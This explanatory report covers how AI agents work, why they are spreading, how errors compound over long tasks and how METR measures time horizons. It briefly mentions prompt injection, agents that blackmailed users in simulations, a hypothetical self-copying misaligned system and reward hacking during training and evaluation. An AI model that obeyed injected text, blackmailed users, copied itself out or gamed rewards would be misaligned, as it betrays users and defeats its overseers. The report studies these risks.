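# Why AI agents are spreading: reasoning models, tool integration and continuous operation, and what each means for safety

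## What an AI agent is and what determines the harm it can do

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools that let it act on other systems. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. In an agent, some of that text works as commands to do things like open a file, search a website or send an email. The agent uses the result to choose its next step, and continues until it reaches its goal or something stops it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that write and repair software. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent operates a web browser.

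The word "agent" is older than the technology, and people use it loosely. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compared seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors, which includes even a thermostat. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) gathered 211 definitions on Twitter before deciding that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Willison (2025) noted that a few weeks later OpenAI was still telling journalists that an agent is a system that works independently on a user's behalf. The ICO's *Annex II*, a survey by Britain's data protection regulator of what drives demand, also mentions "agent washing", in which vendors rebrand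 other technologies as agents. Willison's definition is the most useful for questions of safety because an outsider can check each part of it.

### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles a small job, in which a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The software around the model, called the scaffold (or "harness"), first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and finally the user's request. The model receives the prompt as tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. Providers also charge by the token.

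The model outputs more tokens, which in Bolin's example form some reasoning and then a tool call, a structured request to run the command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. Now that the prompt includes the file's contents, the model might next output a tool call that edits the file. The cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call, such as one saying that the diagram is in place, and control returns to the user. If the user then complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed, a new turn begins, and the prompt still contains everything from the previous one.

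Many scaffolds also stop the loop after a maximum number of steps, which Anthropic's *Building effective agents* recommends for keeping control. The guide emphasizes the results an agent gets from its environment, since they are its only check on whether its last step worked.

At each step, the model's only input is the prompt. OpenAI's server keeps no memory of Codex's previous step, so the scaffold sends the full history each time. If every step adds k tokens, then n steps send k + 2k + … + nk tokens, or k·n(n+1)/2. A hundred steps therefore send 5,050 × k tokens rather than 100 × k. Codex avoids most of the extra computation by reusing earlier results for the unchanged beginning of the prompt, so the model's work grows roughly linearly with the number of steps.

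The context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that a model can handle in one call. A few hundred tool calls can fill it. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version. The agent loses anything the shorter version leaves out, which could include something the user asked for an hour earlier.

People can also intervene in the loop before the agent acts. The model only writes requests, so a scaffold can refuse a request or hold it for approval. The weak point is the material that comes back to the model. Web pages and emails enter the same prompt as the user's instructions, which makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone plants text in material the agent will read, and the agent follows it as an instruction.

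Models became good at this kind of work largely through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards outputs the developer wants and penalises others. Developers can tie the reward to something they can check objectively, such as the correctness of a mathematical proof (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A reasoning model is one trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before it answers or acts.

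### Agents, chatbots and workflows

A chatbot's reply goes to a person, who decides what to do with it. An automated workflow may involve no person, but a programmer has fixed its steps in advance. In Anthropic's example, one model call writes marketing copy and a second translates it. In an agent, the model chooses which steps to take and how many, so a programmer can list beforehand what the agent is able to do but not what it will do.

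A chatbot that can search the web falls near the border between a workflow and an agent. If the scaffold always runs one search on the user's question and pastes in the results, the system is a workflow. If the model instead writes its own queries, reads the results and searches again until it has an answer, it meets Willison's definition of an agent, but it changes nothing outside the conversation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI agents on efficacy, meaning their power to affect their environment, and systems that only observe score zero. They also write that something with no influence on its environment is not an agent, which would exclude the search chatbot.

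Suppose an AI system can find a flight but not book it. It seems more useful to count it as an agent that can do very little than to say it isn't an agent. About the only harm it can do is mislead its user. If it is given a tool for booking the flight, more can go wrong, even though the model is the same. Much of the danger from an agent therefore comes from the system as a whole, which is why Bengio and colleagues distinguish systems from models. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and connections to other applications.

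### Goal complexity, action space and autonomy

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes agents by three properties. One is goal complexity, the ability to pursue a high-level objective by splitting it into parts and adjusting the plan over a long period. This depends on how well the model chooses steps, the size of its context window, and the memory system that carries information between context windows, but not on tools. Stein contrasts customer service agents built on GPT-4, which typically handle simple requests and retain nothing from earlier ones, with a research agent on a newer model such as Claude Opus 4.6, which keeps track of its progress through a long project. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose a six-level scale that runs from no goal at all to agents that generate their own goals. The ability to break a goal into subgoals first appears at the fourth level.

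An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take, which its tools define. ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user gives it a Drive tool, a browser tool plus the password, or a code-running tool plus an access key. The number of tools is a poor measure of action space, since one browser can replace many narrower connections. The glossary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also includes permissions in the term. Permissions can differ between tools within one agent. Bolin notes that the restrictions Codex places on its own command-line tool do not apply to third-party tools, which have to enforce their own.

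Autonomy is how far an agent proceeds without human direction or approval. Stein attributes it to configuration. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but a user can start it in "dangerously-skip-permissions" mode, where the same model with the same tools runs without asking. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* applies this view in a method that scores autonomy from the code used to run the agent, without running the agent.

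Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a property of a deployment that depends on the model's behaviour, the user's habits and the product's design. People set the limit on an agent's autonomy, but the model's behaviour partly determines how close to that limit the agent operates. For example, a model that often stops to ask questions is less autonomous in practice than its settings allow.

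These properties correspond, more or less, to the three technical developments behind the spread of agents:

- Reasoning models raise goal complexity. The match is fairly good, though memory also counts, and memory belongs to the scaffold.
- Tool integration, the growth of standard ways to connect models to other software, widens the action space. This is the closest match.
- Continuous operation, in which an agent runs for long periods or starts on automatic triggers with nobody present, goes with higher autonomy. Here the match is loose.

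An agent's autonomy is a setting that people choose, separate from the infrastructure that keeps it running continuously. An agent on a cloud server can wake every hour and still hold each outgoing email until someone approves it. A programmer can also switch off every approval for a five-minute job and watch the screen throughout. In practice, whoever pays to run an agent around the clock has a reason to remove the approvals, because an agent that waits all night for one gets nothing done.

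### Four kinds of harm

In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) group the risks from AI by cause.

**Misuse** is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, as when a hacker uses an agent to attack critical infrastructure. Shah and colleagues mean harm caused by the system's own user. Stein also counts outsiders who manipulate someone else's agent into leaking data or transferring cryptocurrency. Agents need the wider definition because in prompt injection the attacker is usually not the user.

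**Mistakes** are harms that the system causes without realising it. Shah and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it lacked the information that the line needed maintenance. According to Stein, agents in real use have already made smaller mistakes, such as deleting live databases and exposing patient records.

Shah and colleagues use **misalignment** for harm that an AI system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. In simulations that Stein cites, misaligned agents blackmailed their users. "Knowingly" is hard to apply, and Shah and colleagues concede that their notion of knowledge is very broad and includes biases a model picked up in training. Someone reading the log of a deleted database may be unable to tell a mistake from misalignment. Bengio and colleagues instead define misalignment as a propensity to use abilities in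 ways that conflict with human intentions. This definition is more convenient for agents because it separates the propensity from the opportunity to act on it.

**Structural effects** are harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and that fixing any one of them would not have prevented. For example, thousands of financial agents could cause a bank run by withdrawing deposits at once. Stein describes such risks as mostly theoretical so far.

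The groups overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse. Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to matter less than misuse or misalignment because ordinary testing catches them. But they consider only harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, so their ranking doesn't cover smaller harms, such as a firm losing its customer records.

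### What an agent could do and what it is likely to do

To delete a database, an agent needs the capability, meaning the skill to do it. It also needs what *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls an affordance, which is a resource or opportunity in its environment. A model may write very persuasive emails, for example, but it can't send them without access to an email account. An agent with both capability and affordance may still never delete a database, because something has to trigger the action, whether an attacker, an error or the model's own propensity.

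Propensity varies separately from skill. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) presents tests for four behavioural tendencies, including risk aversion and a readiness to talk at length about subjects one knows little about. Systems with similar capabilities differed in these tendencies, which predictably affected how well they did on tasks. None of the four is a tendency to do harm, so the result supports the distinction between propensity and skill more than any claim about dangerous agents. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats propensity as essential to judging how likely harm is, and describes the science of measuring it as still young.

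Anyone with access to an agent's tools and permissions can work out much of what it could do, but finding out what it is likely to do requires observing its behaviour over many runs under realistic conditions.

High autonomy does not necessarily mean high risk either. Anthropic had its model Claude score nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, meaning how bad the consequences of a failure could be. Automated checks that a computer system was still running averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These scores are a model's rough judgements and are more useful for comparing actions than individually, but the differences here are large.

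Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. One simple way to write this is as a sum over every situation s in which an agent could do damage:

expected harm = Σ p(s) × h(s)

Here p(s) is how often the situation leads to harm and h(s) is how bad the harm is. A new tool adds terms to the sum, and their sizes may be unknown. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 emails a week and one in 10,000 goes to the wrong person, which is about five misdirected emails a year. If a better model halves the error rate and the company responds by having the agent send three times as many emails, the figure rises to about eight, so the yearly harm increases even though the agent is more reliable.

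An agent with more capabilities can cause harm in more ways, almost by definition, but the claim that its expected harm is higher needs evidence. A more capable model may make fewer errors, and a new tool may come with a new approval rule. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, rests on the premise that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier. Stein is more careful, and writes that a large action space is not itself a harm.

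The thesis is that each cause of the spread of AI agents also creates more situations in which an agent can do harm. An agent that can finish a long, useful project can also finish a long, harmful one. An agent connected to another system can damage that system or steal from it, and when an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to notice if it goes wrong. The economic cause, the falling cost of delegating work to agents relative to human labour, gives agents no new abilities, but it puts more of them to work for more hours and makes human review look expensive by comparison. This thesis is about possible harm. Whether harm also becomes more likely, and whether the causes make one another worse, depends on how capable agents have become, what people connect them to and how closely anyone watches them.

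## How reasoning models carry out long plans

An agent with a high-level goal has to get a long series of steps right. To book a trip, for example, it has to search for flights, compare them, enter the dates and the passenger's name, and pay. A mistake at almost any point can spoil the booking. Agents built on GPT-4 in 2023 often failed at long tasks like this even when each step was easy.

### How small errors add up

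Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its chances at one step don't depend on what happened at earlier ones, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then

success = p^n

With p = 0.99, the agent completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. With p = 0.999, it succeeds 90% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find H, the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level s:

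H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. When accuracy per step is already close to 100%, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can manage. A test of single steps would show only a small gain from 99% to 99.9%, even though the agent can now do tasks about ten times as long. This is why Sinha and colleagues think short tests can make AI progress look slower than it is.

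Older models show how sudden the decline can be. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) had agents follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to inspect each point and find the next. GPT-4o-mini succeeded every time on chains of two and four links, but only 20% of the time on eight links and 7% on sixteen. Testing it only on the short chains would have missed this decline.

A p^n decline fit best in 28 of Mittal's 36 combinations of model and task. But it doesn't fit GPT-4o-mini's results on the chains well. If p were constant, a model that completed 20% of the eight-link chains would have failed more than half of the four-link ones. Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, so p was not constant.

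### Whether agents have a half-life

Most real tasks don't divide neatly into steps that someone can count. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length in time instead. Ord's model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, success declines exponentially, as in radioactive decay, and each agent has a half-life T:

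S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

S(t) is the chance that an agent completes a task that takes a person time t. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

Ord compared the model with results from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The model predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which is close given how noisy the data are. The fit suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks, and that agents of the time rarely recovered after failing one. Human success rates did not fit the model. They were about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half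 and still above 20% at twelve hours, or eight half-lives, where the model predicts less than 1%.

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The parameter s sets the timescale, and k sets how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, while people had a k of about 0.37. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get. If so, the half-life model is too pessimistic about very long tasks and too optimistic about short ones.

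However, the same curve can appear even if the hazard never falls within any task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of surviving each hour, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. On average, 60% of attempts survive the first hour and 45% survive two, so 75% of those that survive the first hour also survive the second. The survival rate rises because most attempts at hard tasks have already failed, not because the agent has become more reliable. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with any true value from 0.6 upwards, including values above 1. Ord had raised the possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

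Repeated attempts at the same task show how much tasks differ in difficulty. In Zhao's main analysis of METR's newer data, the hazard appeared to rise for nine of the ten strongest models. But it did not clearly rise for any of the ten when Zhao included only tasks whose length was measured by timing people rather than estimated.

Even this method assumes that the first half-hour of a long task is as hard as a half-hour task, and Zhao's experiments suggest that it may not be. In them, Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, worked through a chain of simple arithmetic steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to account for most of the difference. The half-life is still a useful rule of thumb for average success rates, but nobody has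 yet shown whether agents become more or less reliable during a real task.

### How one mistake leads to another

The p^n formula also assumes that errors are independent. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. In the first experiment, the models had to answer without writing any reasoning.

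All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. Larger models kept going for longer than smaller ones, although both could do a single step. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

One possible reason was the longer text. Another was that the models were copying the pattern of their own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history to make a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, so length was not much of a problem for them. But their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose.

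Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their likely explanation is that models learn from ordinary text to produce whatever would plausibly come next, and the most plausible continuation of a page of wrong sums is another wrong sum. An agent's scaffold sends the history back to the model at every step, so an error can both leave something wrong and make the next error more likely.

When Sinha and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3 models that reason before each answer, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

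### What made longer tasks possible

Agents fail at long tasks mainly because they divide the task badly, get a step wrong, or do not notice and repair an error. Several changes since 2022 have reduced these failures.

The earliest way to help a model carry out a long plan was to have it write some reasoning before it acts. ReAct, a method from 2022, prompts a model to alternate between short written thoughts and tool calls, so that each result can change the plan. This mostly helps the model divide up the task. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested models as customer service agents for a simulated shop that sells computer parts. When asked for a list of customers who had ordered a recalled product, two weaker models, Nova 1 Pro and Mistral Medium, searched the orders without planning and typed the product's name into the field for its ID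 number, instead of looking up the ID first. A written plan uses few tokens and stays in the prompt, where later steps can use it, but the model's reasoning can still be wrong.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made the reasoning itself better. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, were the models that made this approach well known. In DeepSeek's version, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and a program checks each final answer. In the simplest case, a correct answer earns a reward r of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The training software then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

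A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are correct, A is about 1.7 for each correct attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive A more likely and those in attempts with a negative A less likely. If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, A is zero and the attempts don't change the model, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

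Training doesn't require anyone to write out example solutions or mark the intermediate steps. The main benefit is fewer wrong steps, but training can also teach a model to repair errors, because it earns the full reward if it makes a mistake, corrects it and ends correctly. In Sinha and colleagues' task, DeepSeek-V3 could not add up even four numbers in one turn without written reasoning. R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base model, could add up more than 100.

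Reasoning models also use more computation for each answer, which researchers call test-time computation. A model does a limited amount of work per token, so a longer chain of reasoning lets it compute more intermediate results and write them down. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest sum each reasoning model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 added 432 and GPT-5 added 2,176. By the p^n formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

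Another way to use computation is to answer the same question several times and take a vote. If each answer is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong at most 0.03% of the time. Voting on every step this way raises the length of task a model can complete half the time from 69 steps to about 2,300, using three times the computation. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that voted on every step of a puzzle and completed more than a million steps without a mistake. Voting helps much less when the answers share the same error. Sinha and colleagues got only marginal gains from voting on their sums.

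Extra reasoning reduces the number of wrong steps more reliably than it corrects them. *FoE* (2026), a study of errors in reasoning models' chains of thought, found that the models removed very few of these errors by reflecting on their work. One small Qwen model reflected 62.5% less often in its last solution to a problem than in its first.

The last change was to train models on whole tasks with tools. The model receives a goal and a working copy of some software, takes as many steps as it needs, and earns a reward if, for example, the code passes its tests or the database ends up in the right state. This should help most with noticing and repairing errors, because error messages and unexpected results appear only when a model acts. In the simulated shop, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the database listed as "VortexLabs". Gemini 2.5 Pro searched for the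 name with the space, found nothing and said that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched another way. But Ritchie and colleagues compared finished models, so they can't show that this training made the difference.

A single reward at the end of a 200-step task carries little information about which steps were good. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that developers are moving from rewarding the final outcome towards giving feedback on individual steps.

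Even GPT-5.2, the best model in Ritchie and colleagues' tests of December 2025, still failed about 40% of the tasks. The stronger models mostly planned and used tools well, but missed things that a person would infer. GPT-5, for instance, read a message from a customer whose package had arrived and who wanted a refund, but did not classify the request as a return.

### Whether newer models still follow their own mistakes

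Later work suggests that reasoning weakens the effect of earlier errors without always removing it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check those solutions before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one wrong solution lowered the small model GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 19%, but GPT-5 only from 88% to 82%. In the open models the researchers tested further, accuracy usually fell even when the models were told explicitly that the solution was wrong.

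This doesn't necessarily contradict Sinha and colleagues, whose reasoning models never referred back to earlier answers. Cheng and colleagues' models had to read the wrong solution closely. An agent debugging its own code is in the same position, since it can't ignore what it has already written.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested whether a model could work accurately over many steps. gpt-oss-120b had to compute an MD5 hash, a 32-character fingerprint of a text, through 196 tool calls, copying four large numbers correctly from each stage to the next. Of the 34 runs on the main provider that produced an answer, 21 were correct. Another 71 produced no answer, including some development runs that Pai and Xian had stopped.

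The p^n formula predicts 21 successes in 34 runs if p = 0.9975, and 21 in all 105 runs if p = 0.992. So although Pai and Xian present this result as evidence against the formula's pessimism, it seems better evidence that a fairly small model can be more than 99% accurate per step. The success rate collapsed when the scaffold removed the model's earlier reasoning from the prompt. Sinha and colleagues had suspected that removing old reasoning helped protect their models, so the best choice probably depends on whether the task needs that reasoning.

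The strongest models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for simulated 3D worlds in which one event causes the next. On one type of task, the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 dropped sharply at around five steps, while GPT-6 Astra's fell more gradually, to about a fifth of its short-task score at 13 steps. GPT-6 Astra's score fell least when it ran inside OpenAI's Codex, so performance on longer tasks depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

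A score may fall because the later steps are harder or only because there are more steps. To distinguish these causes, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose testing each stage separately and using the results to predict success on the whole task. If an agent completes each of five stages 90% of the time, it should complete all five 59% of the time. If it completes all five only 40% of the time, something about doing them together has made the work harder.

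### How repairing errors changes the formula

Many errors don't ruin the task, because the agent fixes them. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made while using websites and desktop programs. The agents repaired 725 of them without help. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 46% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 66%. The typical repair took two or three steps, although one took 78.

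If an agent repairs a share r of its errors, and a repaired error does no lasting harm, the formula becomes

success = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 and repairs no errors, it completes 37% of 100-step tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's repair rate it completes 58%, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5's it completes 71%. The task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 127 and then to about 200, although it makes errors at the same rate.

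Repair has a much larger effect when something catches errors reliably and the agent can try again. Suppose automatic tests divide the 100 steps into ten stages and detect every failed stage, and the agent has three attempts at each. It completes a stage on a single attempt with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%, and within three attempts 99.9% of the time, so it finishes all ten stages 99% of the time. The number of steps then matters much less than how good the tests are and whether the agent can undo its mistakes. Real tests miss some errors, an agent that has misunderstood the task may fail in the same way three times, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

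Repairing only some errors may not be enough. In Duan and colleagues' data, agents completed 60% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18% when they repaired only some, and 21% when they repaired none. Some of this gap may exist because errors in easier tasks are easier to fix.

An agent also needs to notice when something is wrong. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) asked a small model, with its reasoning turned off, to keep count of the records it had processed, then secretly added ten to the count. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. When each new message included the true count, the model corrected itself within two steps every time.

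Deleting mistakes from an agent's history might reduce self-conditioning, but it doesn't undo the mistakes. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had entered a wrong value while filling in something like a weekly plan, edited the history, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. When they added a note that described the error and gave the correct value, the new model got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% after a note with no useful content. When they rewrote the history as if the agent had entered the correct value, the new model got 44% right, compared with 50% with the unedited history. Both edited versions showed the correct value, but the second gave no sign that the plan still needed fixing.

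Agents also end up with false histories without anyone editing them. Pakhomov and colleagues took their examples from runs in which agents declared 1,074 tasks finished. In 393 of these tasks, the plan contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as successfully entered, although this confirmed only that the tool had stored the value.

### Why agents came to software first

Reinforcement learning needs a very large number of attempts, and something has to judge each one. This is easy in software, where a program can run the tests on a thousand attempts without anyone reading the code, and every attempt can start from a fresh copy of the project. Judging a thousand business plans would take experts weeks, and they would often disagree. The real test of a plan is whether the business succeeds, which might take years to find out.

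The same features help after training. A coding agent receives precise error messages, can rerun the tests after each change, and can go back to an earlier version if it breaks something. These conditions are close to those in the ten-stage example, where an agent with an ordinary error rate almost always finished.

Other factors probably contributed. The internet contains a lot of code, and most people who build AI models are programmers who want help with their own work. More businesses pay for software than for proofs, even though mathematics is at least as easy to check.

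Ord pointed out that a program could score every task in METR's original set, and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Progress on software may therefore be a poor guide to progress on other work.

Developers are now trying to make other jobs checkable. For the simulated shop, people with customer support experience wrote the tasks and the detailed marking guides that another language model used to grade the results. An environment like this can train agents as well as test them. But a model's grading is less reliable than a good software test, and an agent in training may learn to get high marks without doing the work, which is known as reward hacking.

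## How long a task agents can finish, on tests and at work

METR measures an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the agent is expected to finish at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert would need. METR's graph of time horizons against models' release dates has shaped many forecasts. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the test behind the graph "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Inside AI companies, though, agents still fail at many tasks far shorter than the time horizons on the graph.

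### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's measurement starts with a set of tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs 30 minutes and another two hours, the length is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes. According to the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate.

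The agent then attempts every task six times, within a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs in which it passed the automatic check by reward hacking, and correct the scores. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person time t, so p / (1 − p) are the odds of success. A better agent has a higher α, and β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, t = 2^(α/β).

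Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and β is 0.69, so that its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. The odds are 1 to 1 at one hour, 2 to 1 at 30 minutes and 4 to 1 at 15 minutes. Odds of 4 to 1 equal an 80% chance, so the agent's 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes and 80% horizon of 15 minutes fit this curve almost exactly.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so one might finish a two-hour task in half an hour. The horizon also doesn't limit how long a scaffold can keep an agent running. A long task has to be a single connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people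 could divide them up.

At its 50% horizon, a model succeeds in about half its attempts overall, but it completes some tasks every time and fails others every time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models and tasks that Nguyen and Fithian examined, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, whereas about 60% would have been if the runs were independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than the overall success rate suggests.

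METR's human testers start each task without background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows the project would usually be faster, so an agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do what that employee does in two hours.

### The trend up to November 2026

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and gave new estimates for 14 models, including these:

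| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, according to *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The test had too few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

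The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. It is 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. It also depends on the tasks. On the older set, the figure for models since 2023 was 165 days. The revision made growth look faster because it lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The two sets share 155 tasks, so, as Zhao points out, the newer results don't independently confirm the older ones.

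The research group Epoch AI found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that several other measures had clearly sped up at around the same time, which seemed to coincide with the release of reasoning models in 2024. The group warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose correctness is hard to check.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that tested judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.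 In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

Two tests are limited evidence, and METR's staff may be unusually demanding judges of evaluations. But the result fits Ord's point about reinforcement learning and tasks that a program can score.

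### Which parts of the measurement are solid

Nguyen and Fithian questioned the straight line in METR's formula, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They replaced log₂(t) with a spline, a flexible curve that can bend to fit the data:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

They fitted one shared f to the results of 26 models. The curve was close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 30 minutes was hardly more difficult for the models than one that takes two minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

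This mostly changes the estimates for models of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the straight line and the spline give almost the same results, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Their finding matters more for forecasts, because the tasks they analysed went up to about 30 hours and nobody knows the curve's shape beyond that. Horizons could jump from days to weeks with only a modest gain in ability if the curve has another flat stretch, or stall while models keep improving if it becomes steeper.

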